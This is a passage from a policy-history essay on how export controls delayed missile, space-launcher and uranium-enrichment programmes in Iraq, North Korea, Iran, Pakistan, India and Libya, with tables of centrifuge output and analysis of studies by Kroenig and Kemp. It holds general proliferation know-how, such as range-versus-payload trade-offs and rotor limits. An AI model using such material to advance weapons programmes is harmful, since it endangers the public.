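| | Scud-B | Al-Hussein |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum range | 300 km | at least 600 km (650 km in the CIA's report) |
| Warhead | 1,000 kg | 500 kg |
| Propellant | about 3.9 tonnes | about 5 tonnes |
| Accuracy (radius within which half the missiles land) | 1 km | 1.6–3.2 km |

The rocket equation explains how Iraq doubled the range without a better engine:

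final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when the fuel runs out)

Iraq kept the same engine and type of fuel, so the exhaust speed did not change. Adding fuel and lightening the warhead both increased the ratio of the missile's mass at launch to its mass after the fuel had burned. Extra fuel adds much more to the launch mass than to the final mass, and a lighter warhead reduces the final mass by a larger proportion than the launch mass. For example, a rocket with 6 tonnes of fuel and 3 tonnes of everything else, including a 1-tonne warhead, has a ratio of 9 ÷ 3, or 3. Halving the warhead and adding a tonne of fuel raises the ratio to 9.5 ÷ 2.5, or 3.8, and increases the final speed by about a fifth. Over short distances, range grows roughly with the square of speed, so this rocket would fly nearly 50% farther. The example ignores air resistance and gravity during the climb.

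Extending the range made Iraq's missile less accurate. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Missile Program Profile* says the Al-Hussein apparently kept the Scud-B's guidance system, so its errors grew over the longer distance. On the published figures, half the missiles would land within an area 2.6 to 10 times as large as the Scud-B's, each with half the payload. This mattered little against a city the size of Tehran, but it made the missile a poor weapon against an airfield.

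The Iraqi version of the Scud was also unreliable. A Scud's warhead stays attached to the empty body all the way down. The Iraqi version's weight was distributed differently and it re-entered the atmosphere faster, and a substantial proportion broke up before impact. The Department of Defense gives no percentage, but Iranian, Israeli and coalition observers all reported the breakups.

Iraq then tried to get more range from the same design. The Al-Abbas was supposed to reach 950 km with a warhead of at most 250 kg. It flew about 850 km in a 1988 test, but Iraq abandoned it in 1990 because of stability and guidance problems. In December 1989 Iraq launched a space rocket whose first stage was a bundle of five Scud-type missiles. It left the pad but then collapsed between stages.

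Being denied missile technology delayed Iraq very little in getting a missile that could reach Tehran. The Al-Hussein, a modified Scud, took little more than a year to develop, while the Condor II project ran for about six years without a flight. Even if every supplier had cooperated, the Condor II would probably have arrived after the war with Iran ended in August 1988. The MTCR can't have prompted the Scud work, because the feasibility study began before the regime existed and the Soviet Union was not a member.

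### Engines from air-defence missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km. The ban was much stricter than the MTCR because inspectors enforced it inside Iraq. Iraq could still make short-range missiles. It built one, eventually called the Al-Samoud 2, around the engine of the SA-2, a Soviet air-defence missile from the 1950s.

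*The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003), a report by UN inspectors at UNMOVIC, found that Iraq had imported about 380 of these engines in breach of sanctions and taken others from around 180 of its own missiles. Iraq had struggled to make the engine itself. The guidance system combined parts from several old missiles and worked rather badly, though well enough for stable flight. Iraq aimed to make ten missiles a month but fell short. NTI's *Iraq Missile Overview* attributes the shortfall directly to sanctions and earlier monitoring.

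At least 13 test flights exceeded the 150 km limit, so in early 2003 inspectors ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles and saw 72 broken up. Iraq fired about five at the invading forces that spring, then withdrew the rest because of failures. Twelve years of sanctions had left Iraq with a less capable missile than the one it had built in little more than a year in the 1980s, though this was partly because it was trying to appear to obey the limit.

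The MTCR's record in this period was weaker. The CIA's report found substantial evidence that companies in member states had supplied Iraq with missile parts and technical help, including gyroscopes from Russia. The report added that only some of these items may have been under MTCR control.

### North Korea, Iran and Pakistan

North Korea got the Scud from Egypt instead of buying it from the Soviet Union. Egypt sent at least two of its own missiles for North Korea to copy, and in return North Korea helped Egypt set up production. North Korean engineers then built the Nodong, a larger missile of similar design, and first tested it in 1993. The CIA's report gives its range as 1,300 km, more than four times the Scud-B's.

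The Nodong spread quickly to states that Western suppliers had refused. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) cites unnamed officials who said plans for it reached Pakistan as early as 1993, at the start of a relationship in which Pakistan later supplied centrifuge technology. Pakistan tested its version, the Ghauri, in April 1998. Iran tested the Shahab-3, also a Nodong derivative, three months later.

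The trade continued after both tests. In June 1999 Indian customs officers searched a North Korean ship carrying sugar and 148 crates described as "water purification machinery". *Beyond Nonproliferation* (Ellis, 2001) reports that the crates held machine tools, missile parts and Scud blueprints, probably for Pakistan.

None of this trade needed a licence from an MTCR member. Ellis argued that export controls were largely unable to reach these "secondary" suppliers, although they might still slow a programme or raise its cost. Braun and Chyba warned that trade among poorer states would eventually make the regimes "moot". Chatelus accepts that North Korea and Pakistan have gone a long way towards independence from foreign suppliers, but says they still run into technical bottlenecks where controls can help.

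All three countries later moved towards solid fuel. A Scud-type liquid-fuel missile needs a convoy of tankers and support vehicles, and it is vulnerable while the crew fuels it. Pakistan tested a solid-fuel missile, the Shaheen, a year after the Ghauri. Iran followed in 2008 with the Sejjil, which has two stages and a range of about 2,000 km. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile, which used liquid fuel, in 2017, and its first solid-fuel one, the Hwasong-18, in April 2023. It tested a larger model, the Hwasong-19, in October 2024 and paraded a newer one, the Hwasong-20, a year later.

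### Dead end or training ground?

The Scud design reached its limits fairly soon. Iraq's attempts to develop it beyond the Al-Hussein failed, and the Nodong needed a bigger engine. Many analysts think North Korea's later long-range liquid-fuel missiles owe more to a different Soviet engine, from the 1960s, than to the Scud. If so, North Korea was still using an old design, but it had to start again with that engine rather than keep enlarging the one it knew.

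The Scud was more useful as training, though it taught engineers only some of the skills they needed. UNMOVIC found that Iraqi engineers used what they had learned about Scud guidance and launchers in the Al-Samoud 2. Solid-fuel missiles require an industry that can mix and cast propellant, which engineers don't learn to do by copying a liquid-fuel engine. Iraq's interest in solid fuel came from a small artillery rocket it developed with Yugoslavia, and its later work also used production equipment left over from the Condor II. Inspectors had declared this equipment destroyed, but Iraq repaired some of it. Iran's solid-fuel missiles also grew partly out of artillery rockets. Both countries therefore worked on Scud-based and solid-fuel missiles side by side for years, and the Scud work gave them a usable weapon while they learned the harder technology.

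Iran was still using missiles from the older line in June 2025. The more than 500 ballistic missiles it fired at Israel that month included liquid-fuel descendants of the Shahab-3 as well as newer solid-fuel types. North Korea, which began by copying a Soviet missile, now supplies Russia. Russia has been firing North Korean solid-fuel missiles at Ukraine since the end of 2023.

North Korea took roughly four decades to get from copying Scuds to building a solid-fuel intercontinental missile. Nobody knows how many of those years were due to the denial of technology, because the country was also very poor and may not have been trying to build such a missile for much of that time.

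### India's cryogenic engine

India's case is better documented, and it concerns a space rocket rather than a weapon. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen, kept at about −253°C, with liquid oxygen, kept at about −183°C. It gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted one for the upper stage of a new launcher, the GSLV, to put two-tonne communications satellites into high orbit without paying foreign companies to launch them.

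ISRO had passed up earlier chances to develop or buy cryogenic engines. A small team began work on them in 1971, but ISRO dropped the project within a few years. In the mid-1970s a French company offered its technology for 10 million rupees, and ISRO declined because it didn't want to take people away from work on another engine. When ISRO sought the technology abroad in the late 1980s, the French price was 10 billion rupees, with restrictions on commercial use. Japan refused, and talks with the United States failed.

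By then ISRO had estimated, from other countries' experience, that developing the engine without help would take about 15 years, compared with six using imported technology. In January 1991 it signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet commercial space agency, for two finished stages and the technology to make more. The price was 2.35 billion rupees, or about $128 million.

The engine was about 50 times over the MTCR's limit on total impulse, a measure of thrust multiplied by burning time. The United States had just changed its law to allow sanctions in such cases. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) reports that S. Chandrashekhar, an ISRO official, warned that sanctions were inevitable and that the weakening Soviet Union would not withstand American pressure. He later said that no one in ISRO was willing to listen to him.

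The United States imposed sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos in May 1992. It also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, $400 million in space station work and access to the commercial launch market. In July 1993 Russia told India that it could not continue the technology transfer. Under a revised contract India eventually received seven finished stages, but not the right to learn how to make them. American officials had reportedly cared less about the engines than about the know-how that would come with them.

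### How much of the delay came from denial?

In July 1993, ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, told The Hindu that a launcher with an Indian engine would be ready in about four years. ISRO started its own project in April 1994. The first flight, on 15 April 2010, failed. An Indian engine first worked in orbit on 5 January 2014, when it launched a 1,982 kg satellite, as the government told the Parliament of India (2014).

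More than 20 years therefore passed between Russia's withdrawal and India's success. ISRO's own estimates give a rough way of dividing them up:

| | Start | ISRO's estimate | Engine ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Soviet technology | January 1991 | 6 years | early 1997 |
| Alone, after the refusal | April 1994 | 15 years | spring 2009 |
| What happened | April 1994 | | January 2014 |

On these figures, India would have waited until 1997 even if it had not been denied the technology. Denial explains about 12 more years of waiting, up to 2009, but not the roughly five years after that.

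Denial probably accounts for less than 12 years of the delay. Rao's four-year promise suggests that ISRO badly overestimated how fast it could absorb foreign technology. If the transfer had taken 12 years instead of six, the Indian engine would have been ready in 2003, and denial would account for only about six years. *Frontline* asked S. Ramakrishnan, a senior ISRO engineer, why a flight-worthy stage had taken 18 years even though some Russian technology had arrived before 1993. He said that transferring such a complex system was an involved process, and described a catastrophic test failure that damaged the test stand and took considerable time to understand.

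Engineering problems caused only part of the delay. In 1994 police arrested S. Nambi Narayanan, who headed the cryogenic work, on a false charge of espionage. The Space Review says the programme suffered significantly, though it is hard to say how many months it lost. ISRO also might not have needed the Soviet contract if it had accepted the cheap French offer in the 1970s.

The Russian stages let the GSLV fly in 2001 without an Indian engine, but only two of the first six flew on successful launches. The Russian stage caused two of the four failures, and Indian boosters caused the other two.

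The Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) argues that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage by building their own capabilities. India's experience with cryogenic engines partly supports this. The country now makes its own, but that took two decades, and in the meantime ISRO paid foreign companies to launch most of its heavier satellites.

### Why India's missiles kept going

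India avoided a similar delay in its ballistic missiles mainly because they didn't need the technology that Russia withheld. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Space Aid to India*, India turned its first space launcher, the SLV-3, into the Agni medium-range missile in the 1980s. The SLV-3 used solid fuel, and India had built up its solid-fuel industry with French help well before the MTCR existed. India first tested the Agni in 1989, two years before it signed the Soviet contract.

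A cryogenic engine would have added little to these missiles. Ghoshal (2015), in *India's GSLV Mark III*, notes that a long-range missile would be awkward to operate if its fuel had to stay extremely cold. The United States opposed the transfer, arguing that learning to fit rocket stages together would help with long-range missiles. That is plausible, but India was already flying multi-stage solid-fuel rockets and had other ways to learn it.

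The refusal therefore badly set back India's civilian launcher but barely affected its weapons. In June 2016 the United States welcomed India into the MTCR. A little over two months later, the GSLV made its first operational flight with an Indian cryogenic engine, as the Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal, curbs hit cryogenic engine project* reported.

The clearest delay among these cases was to India's space launcher, which lost between six and 12 years because ISRO had no older engine that could do the same job. Argentina gave up its missile. Iraq gained range quickly by giving up half the payload, much of the accuracy and a good deal of reliability. Pakistan and Iran gained range by buying a North Korean missile, and accepted that it was inaccurate and slow to prepare for launch until they had solid-fuel missiles of their own.

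## Weaker materials and slower centrifuges, 1980s to 2026

A state can also keep its chosen process and replace one material or component with a poorer one. Iraq did this on a small scale in its calutron programme. Iran did it with centrifuges for decades, and inspectors counted its machines closely enough to allow a rough estimate of how much the substitution set Iran back.

### Graphite and power supplies in Iraq

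Iraq's calutrons caught the separated uranium in graphite collectors. The best grade of graphite needed an export permit, so Iraq bought the next best, according to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. In 1988 Iraq tried to make its own graphite, with poor results, and gave up a year later because it could easily buy the lower grade abroad.

The Tarmiya plant also needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies. Very few companies made them, and Iraq feared that large orders would alarm the companies' governments. It bought about 40, copied some of them, and used simpler parts wherever the originals were hard to get. Most of the parts still came from abroad, and Jafar, the head of the programme, suggested to inspectors that Iraq could not have built the power supplies entirely from scratch.

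Iraq made the power supplies itself because it expected trouble if it ordered too many, although nobody had refused to sell them. Munir Khan had taken a similar precaution in Pakistan by stockpiling equipment.

*Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* gives no figure for how much either substitution reduced performance. The copied power supplies may have caused some of the separators' short circuits, but any harm was probably small compared to the trouble with ion sources and vacuum parts.

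### Why the rotor limits the machine

A centrifuge separates more uranium if its rotor, the spinning cylinder, is longer or spins faster. But spinning stretches the rotor's wall, and the stress grows with the wall's density and with the square of its speed. The top speed therefore rises with the square root of the material's strength divided by its density. A rotor made of a material four times as strong for its weight could spin twice as fast before it burst.

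Long rotors also vibrate violently at certain speeds, which they must pass through to reach operating speed. Designers deal with this by joining short tubes with flexible sections called bellows, which must bend and withstand the full stress of spinning.

The early European machines, made of aluminium and steel, produced 1 SWU a year or less. By 2004 Urenco had carbon-fibre machines approaching 100 SWU a year, Jack Boureston reports in a history of the centrifuge for Nuclear Engineering International. A country that cannot buy the strongest steel or carbon fibre can still make aluminium rotors, but it needs many more of them for the same output.

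### Khan's later customers

Iran, Libya and North Korea all got centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan, who had started selling it after building Pakistan's plant. Voûte and Lincy (2021) report in *Beyond the IR-1* that he sent Iran incomplete designs and parts for Pakistan's first machine in the late 1980s. In the mid-1990s he sent fuller designs for that machine and designs for a faster second model.

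Libya bought the most centrifuge equipment but made the least progress. Boureston reports that it failed to produce a working centrifuge in the 1980s, even with a European expert's help. In 1997 it received 20 assembled machines of the first type and most of the parts for another 200. It later ordered 10,000 of the better model, and parts for these began to arrive in December 2002. A year later Libya gave up its weapons programmes, and inspectors found the equipment still in its boxes. Libya could get good materials through Khan, but it had nobody who could use them to build a working plant.

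Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, argues that Khan's sales are partly evidence that export controls worked, because without them Iran and Libya might have bought what they wanted from established suppliers. He also thinks both countries went to Khan largely to hide their plants from inspectors, which a legal purchase would not have let them do. So it is hard to know whether they would have turned Khan down if someone else had been willing to sell.

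### Iran's machines

Iran's first model, the IR-1, is a copy of Pakistan's first machine and has an aluminium rotor. The later models in the table have carbon-fibre rotors. The output figures are for machines working in full-size cascades and come from Voûte and Lincy for the IR-1 and from the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) for the rest. The numbers installed are from Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025).

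| Model | SWU a year | First tested with uranium | Large-scale production begins | Machines needed for 10,000 SWU a year | Installed, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | about 0.8 | late 1990s | 2007 | 12,500 | 7,260 |
| IR-2m | 3.67 | 2009 | 2020 | 2,700 | 7,060 |
| IR-4 | 3.3 | 2009 | 2021 | 3,000 | 4,321 |
| IR-6 | about 5.25 | 2013 | 2021 | 1,900 | 3,256 |

Iranian officials have claimed much more, including 10 SWU for the IR-6. Iran has also tested larger models, such as the IR-9, but had installed only one of each by 2025. The institute thinks Iran worked on far too many designs for a commercial programme and meant some of them mainly to impress people at home.

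Iran began centrifuge work in 1985, received blueprints for what became the IR-1 in about 1987 and needed roughly another ten years to get a machine running. Its first full cascade, of 164 machines, produced enriched uranium in April 2006, about 19 years after the blueprints arrived. Pakistan, using designs from the same source, had produced weapons-grade uranium eight years after authorising its laboratory.

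Export controls explain only part of the difference. Iran's first designs were incomplete, and it was at war with Iraq until 1988. It also suspended enrichment for most of the period from late 2003 to early 2006 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. Despite the controls, it imported a good deal, including about 2,000 components by 2002. R. Scott Kemp argues that a country can build simple centrifuges without controlled imports. If he is right, Iran was slow with the IR-1 mostly because it lacked experience.

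### The steel that Iran could not easily buy

Pakistan's second machine had a rotor of very strong steel. According to the institute, Iran appears to have had trouble buying this steel, so it turned to carbon fibre. Carbon fibre is the better material for a fast rotor, but it was difficult to make good parts from it, especially the bellows.

The only difference Voûte and Lincy could find between Iran's IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges is that the IR-2m has steel bellows and the IR-4 has carbon-fibre ones. Iran began testing both in early 2009. It had a full IR-2m cascade at its pilot plant in October 2011 but did not complete an IR-4 cascade until about November 2013. The institute estimates that the IR-4 also does about 10 percent less work. Replacing the steel in this one part seems to have delayed Iran by about two years and reduced each machine's output by about a tenth. Both figures are rough,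 since Iran may have had other reasons for installing the IR-4 slowly.

Iran also got less from its carbon-fibre rotors than the material allows. The institute found that the output of Iran's newer machines had grown mostly because they were longer, and concluded that Iran had difficulty running them at the higher speeds. Because carbon-fibre bellows were so hard to make, Iran kept developing short models that don't need them.

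The shortage of steel may have stopped production of the IR-2m for some years. Burkhard and Albright, in *Further Indications of Iran’s Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel*, noted that Iran had made none of these machines in years, leading to speculation that it lacked the steel for the bellows. They could not tell whether Iran had since learned to make the steel or found a foreign supplier. It probably did one or the other, because the number of IR-2m machines it had rose from about 1,000 in August 2021 to about 7,000 by May 2025.

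Voûte and Lincy conclude that trade restrictions slowed Iran but mattered less as its own industry improved. In 2011 a United Nations panel listed "choke point" items Iran needed and could not make. Ten years later, Voûte and Lincy thought most of these items were probably no longer a serious obstacle.

### Making up for slow machines with numbers

Iran made up for the IR-1's very low output by installing more machines. In the years before the 2015 nuclear deal, NTI counted more than 15,000 at Natanz, the main enrichment plant, and 2,710 at Fordow, a smaller one inside a mountain. At 0.8 SWU a year each, they could do about 14,000 SWU a year. South Africa's pilot plant did somewhat less than that and supplied enriched uranium for about one bomb a year, so for a weapons programme the aluminium rotor mainly raised the cost.

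Breakdowns were part of that cost. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that failure rates for the IR-1 often exceeded 20 percent a year. At 20 percent, a plant with 17,700 machines would lose about 3,500 a year, and Iran would have to replace them all to keep the same number running.

Breakdowns can also limit the size of a plant. Suppose a country can make 3,000 machines a year and a fifth of its installed machines fail each year. The plant stops growing at 15,000 machines, because all the new ones then go to replace broken ones. With IR-1s, that is 12,000 SWU a year, less than a tenth of the roughly 140,000 a large power reactor needs annually. To expand further, the country would need more factories or a better machine, and a better machine may need the material it cannot buy.

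Iran's enrichment capacity grew considerably once it had better centrifuges. In November 2021 it had about 2,100 advanced centrifuges and 6,290 IR-1s. The institute calculated that the advanced machines as a group produced 48 percent more than the IR-1s, which means each did the work of more than four IR-1s on average. By May 2025 all of Iran's installed machines could have done about 63,000 SWU a year, based on the output figures in the table. IR-1s made up a third of the machines but less than a tenth of this capacity. Iran would have needed almost 79,000 IR-1s to match it.

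Large numbers of machines are also harder to hide. The institute estimated in 2021 that about 650 IR-6 centrifuges, fed with the uranium Iran had already enriched to 20 and 60 percent, could make enough weapons-grade material for a bomb in about a month. A plant that small could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Iran had designed Fordow for several thousand of the slower IR-1s, though even that plant went undiscovered for six or seven years.

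### Sabotage, sanctions and the nuclear deal

Refusals by suppliers were only one of the things that held Iran back. The 11 years between the IR-2m centrifuge's first tests in 2009 and its use for large-scale production in 2020 overstate the effect of the embargo, because development took about four of those years and Iran spent most of the other seven under limits it had agreed to. Iran had installed six large cascades of IR-2m machines at Natanz by August 2013 but did not feed them with uranium. An interim agreement that November and then the 2015 nuclear deal kept them out of production until after 2019.

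The deal did less to stop research. In November 2019 Iran began installing seven centrifuge models that it had left out of the long-term plan it gave inspectors. The institute takes this as a sign that design work had continued while the deal was in force, and had secretly sped up by May 2018, when the United States left the deal.

The effects of sabotage are harder to measure. In 2010 thousands of centrifuges at Natanz were standing idle, and reports blamed a computer virus called Stuxnet. La Radioactivité's *Technical Challenges* describes the virus's role in a brief halt to enrichment that year as unclear. IR-1s failed so often anyway that outsiders would have had difficulty telling an attack from ordinary breakdowns.

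The attacks of 2020 and 2021 had a clearer effect. The first wrecked a new assembly centre at Natanz that could have assembled several thousand advanced centrifuges a year. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022) estimates that its temporary replacement could assemble only a few hundred. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and destroyed or damaged thousands of centrifuges, and in June a drone hit a factory at Karaj that made centrifuge parts.

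Eisenstadt (2025), in *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program*, thinks covert action was bringing diminishing returns by then and may have been counterproductive. Iran replaced the machines damaged in April with better ones and started enriching to 60 percent, using IR-4s and IR-6s even though it had more experience with the older models. Between November 2021 and May 2025 it added about 12,600 advanced centrifuges, or roughly 3,600 a year, so the loss of the assembly centre delayed it by a few years at most.

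Financial sanctions probably did the least to slow the centrifuges. Eisenstadt puts Iran's lost income from nuclear and other sanctions at hundreds of billions of dollars over 40 years, but the institute found no sign that cost constrained the centrifuge programme. Sanctions on trade in materials work differently, as a form of supplier denial, and they partly caused the trouble over steel.

### The strikes of June 2025 and after

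By mid-May 2025 Iran had about 409 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to the IAEA. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) estimated that the cascades then enriching uranium could do about 19,000 SWU a year. A year later Iran's capacity was roughly 48,000 SWU a year, if Iran Watch's count of working machines and the outputs in the table are right.

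In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of the almost 22,000 installed centrifuges. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* records that a second American and Israeli campaign, which began on 1 March 2026, hit some of the sites again.

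Nobody outside Iran knows what is left. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing started, and inspectors never saw it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report of November 2026 saying the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. The IAEA (2025) had already lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made, and did not expect to reconstruct the count.

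Three months before the first strikes, Eisenstadt estimated that Iran could restore a significant enrichment capability within a year or two if it moved quickly, because a small secret plant might need only a few hundred advanced machines. Iran would have needed a larger plant when the IR-1 was its only working model. Events since then have neither confirmed nor refuted Eisenstadt's estimate.

### North Korea

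Khan reportedly confessed to sending North Korea centrifuge designs, a small number of assembled machines and a "shopping list" of what it would need to make thousands more. Supplier countries stopped some of North Korea's purchases. In 2003, for example, Germany blocked a shipment of aluminium tubing because officials believed it was for centrifuge casings, even though the tubing was not on any control list. Blackford still thought in 2005 that North Korea might soon be able to enrich uranium on an industrial scale with little further outside help.

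Early estimates of North Korea's programme assumed simple centrifuges. Boureston cites a 2003 estimate of a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, each doing around 1 SWU a year, and another estimate, prepared for the Japanese government, that implied 1 to 2 SWU each. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. His hosts said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades and could do 8,000 SWU a year, and that North Korea had made all the parts itself. That would be 4 SWU a year per centrifuge, about as good as Iran's second generation, but Hecker had no way to check the figure.

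IAEA inspectors have not been in North Korea since 2009, so outsiders work mainly from satellite images. In *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?* (2025), Lewis and Lair identified a probable new plant from its central hall, which was about 95 metres long and 24 wide and resembled the hall at Kangson, a known enrichment site near Pyongyang. Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that the agency has since identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades on two floors. An annex at Kangson apparently began operating in January 2026. By late October, builders had finished the outside of another extension at Yongbyon, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

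The new plant's enrichment capacity is uncertain even with a count of its cascades. The building has room for roughly 4,800 centrifuges if each cascade holds about 170, as in Iran, or more than 9,000 if each holds about 330, as Hecker's figures imply. At 1 to 5 SWU a year per machine, the plant's capacity could be as low as 4,800 SWU a year or as high as 46,000. The lower figure would suggest that North Korea is still making up for poor rotors by building larger plants, and the higher one that it has largely solved the rotor problem.

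Either way, the refusals did not stop North Korea from expanding, and it no longer seems to mind being seen. The IAEA identified the second Yongbyon plant partly from photographs North Korean state media published of Kim Jong Un's visit in June 2026.

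## How researchers measured the delay, 1992 to 2025

Losing a French reprocessing plant delayed Pakistan's first bomb by a year or two at most, while losing Soviet know-how delayed India's rocket engine by between six and 12 years. Since the early 1990s researchers have compared many programmes to find a more general answer. They disagree a good deal, partly because some study whether a state ever got the bomb, others how long it took to build a machine, and others why it never started a programme.

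### Buying time

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for several committees of Congress, gives the standard case for controls. They make a weapons programme costlier and harder, which can "buy valuable time" for other measures, though they cannot block it completely. How much time depends on the weapon, the buyer's skills, how easily officials can police the goods, how well suppliers cooperate and how strictly they enforce their rules. The office wrote that controls may do little in some circumstances and may cause significant delays in others. It did not quantify these effects because it considered the benefits of controls hard to measure.

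Its suggestion that the government publish data on approved dual-use exports might have helped by letting outside researchers look for buying patterns that revealed a secret programme. But licensing records miss part of the effect of export controls, because some buyers never place an order. Iraq copied foreign power supplies because it feared that large orders would alarm the sellers' governments, so those governments had no large orders to refuse.

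The value of a delay also depends on what happens during it. Brazil and Argentina opened their plants to inspectors after elected governments replaced their military rulers, so a delay of a few years there may have mattered a great deal. Pakistan's leaders wanted the bomb as much in 1983 as they had in 1975. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* applies the same reasoning to AI export controls, which it predicts will provide only a limited window of time.

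### Does foreign help lead to a bomb?

If refusals slow a programme, help should speed it up. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, tested this with data on countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted a state as assisted once another state had helped it build enrichment or reprocessing plants, given it a significant amount of weapons-grade material or helped it design a weapon. Help with ordinary reactors or missiles did not count. Twelve states qualified, from China in 1958 to Libya and North Korea in 1997. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, compared with only six of all the other countries.

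Kroenig expects help to matter because the recipient gets working designs, learns from people who have already made the mistakes, and spends less. The recipient may also finish before other governments can apply much pressure. For example, France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and by the time American intelligence understood the scale of the project, Washington had few options left.

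The assisted states were unusual to begin with, so comparing the totals is not a fair test. They had a long-running rival in about three-quarters of the yearly observations, and heavy industry in about the same share. For the other countries, both figures were about a quarter. Kroenig therefore used a hazard model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that a state without the bomb will acquire it in a given year. He ran the model on all countries, then only on those with weapons programmes. Finally, he paired assisted cases with unassisted ones that had similar wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and politics.

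| Comparison | Countries | Yearly chance of getting the bomb, with help compared to without | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 156 | 8.1 times | 2.3 to 28 times |
| Countries with weapons programmes | 18 | 4.4 times | 1.1 to 17 times |
| Matched cases | 48 | 12.8 times | 1.7 to 96 times |

The ranges, calculated from the standard errors that Kroenig published, are very wide. The row for weapons programmes is the most useful for judging delay, since all those states were trying to build weapons. If a programme without help has a 3 percent chance of succeeding each year, its average wait is 33 years. Multiplying that chance by 4.4 cuts the wait to under eight years, but the two ends of the range give waits of about 30 years and about two, so the result is a poor guide to how much time help saves.

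The finding also rests on three countries. It holds if any one of them is left out, but Kroenig reports in a note that leaving out any two makes it statistically insignificant. He counts Pakistan, one of the three, as assisted from 1974 because of French work on reprocessing, although France withdrew before delivering the main equipment and the first Pakistani bomb used uranium. Chinese help fits his argument better. He writes that China gave Pakistan enrichment technology, a bomb design and significant quantities of highly enriched uranium between 1981 and 1986. Kroenig also lists Egypt among the assisted states, for French help with reprocessing in 1980, but uses it as his example of a state that could not find a supplier.

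Matching cannot remove the bias that probably comes from differences in motive, because Kroenig had no direct measure of how much each government wanted a bomb. A government that badly wants one will look harder for a supplier and will also work harder at everything else. The estimate falls by nearly half when he compares only states with weapons programmes, which suggests that motive accounts for some of the apparent effect of help.

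Two of his other results bear on substitution. States with heavy industry, which he defined as making steel at home and having more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity, were about 31 times as likely to get the bomb in a given year as states without it. That effect was far larger than the effect of foreign help, and it suggests that an industrial state can make up for a refusal more easily than a poor one. He also found that states that had received help with ordinary reactors were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons.

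Kroenig suggests that some governments gave up the option of a bomb in return for civilian technology, which is the bargain the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers. Gibbons's case studies in *Supply to Deny* (2019) support this, describing how offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join the treaty and similar agreements. Miller likewise argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian programmes give a state more technical capacity but also have political effects that hold it back from building a bomb. A supplier that refused to sell anything nuclear might therefore do less to prevent the spread of weapons than one that refused only the dangerous parts.

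### Kemp's simple centrifuge

R. Scott Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, drew on the history of the centrifuge in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, Kemp examined 21 programmes and found that 14 countries had succeeded with minimal resources. MIT News reported his finding that existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

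Kemp adds that secret centrifuge plants are extremely hard to detect. He wants governments to pay more attention to why states seek the bomb and to rely less on withholding technology. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* praises the article but points out that American nuclear specialists have been divided over this question since 1945, and says one article is unlikely to settle it.

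Kemp's basic machine has a short rotor without bellows, so it avoids the vibration problems of A. Q. Khan's stolen design. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* cites Kemp's estimate that states developing the basic machine on their own took two years on average, while Pakistan's design took six.

The best reply to Kemp is that some states may take a very long time to build a machine that most could build in principle. Iran needed about 19 years to get from blueprints to a full working cascade, and Libya never succeeded. Iraqi engineers who started from published designs had only leaking, vibrating machines before German experts arrived. The two-year average also cannot include programmes that never finished, so it is probably too optimistic for a state whose success is in doubt.

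Going from a working prototype to a plant also takes much more work. To make enough material for about one bomb a year, a state whose centrifuges did 1 SWU each would have to keep roughly 10,000 of them running together.

Montgomery attributes much of the difficulty to tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. A blueprint gives a part's dimensions but not why the designer chose them or which other materials would work. A country with few engineers and machine shops will struggle to work this out, and export controls make it harder to buy what it cannot make.

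Kemp would probably answer that Iran, Libya and Iraq were slow because they started with the wrong machine. Iran and Libya bought versions of Khan's design, and Iraq began with an American one from before the 1960s. On this view they might have finished sooner if nobody had offered them anything better. If so, it is odd that governments kept paying smugglers for the harder machine. Montgomery thinks they wanted a shortcut because they lacked confidence in their own industry, and that lack of confidence may have been justified.

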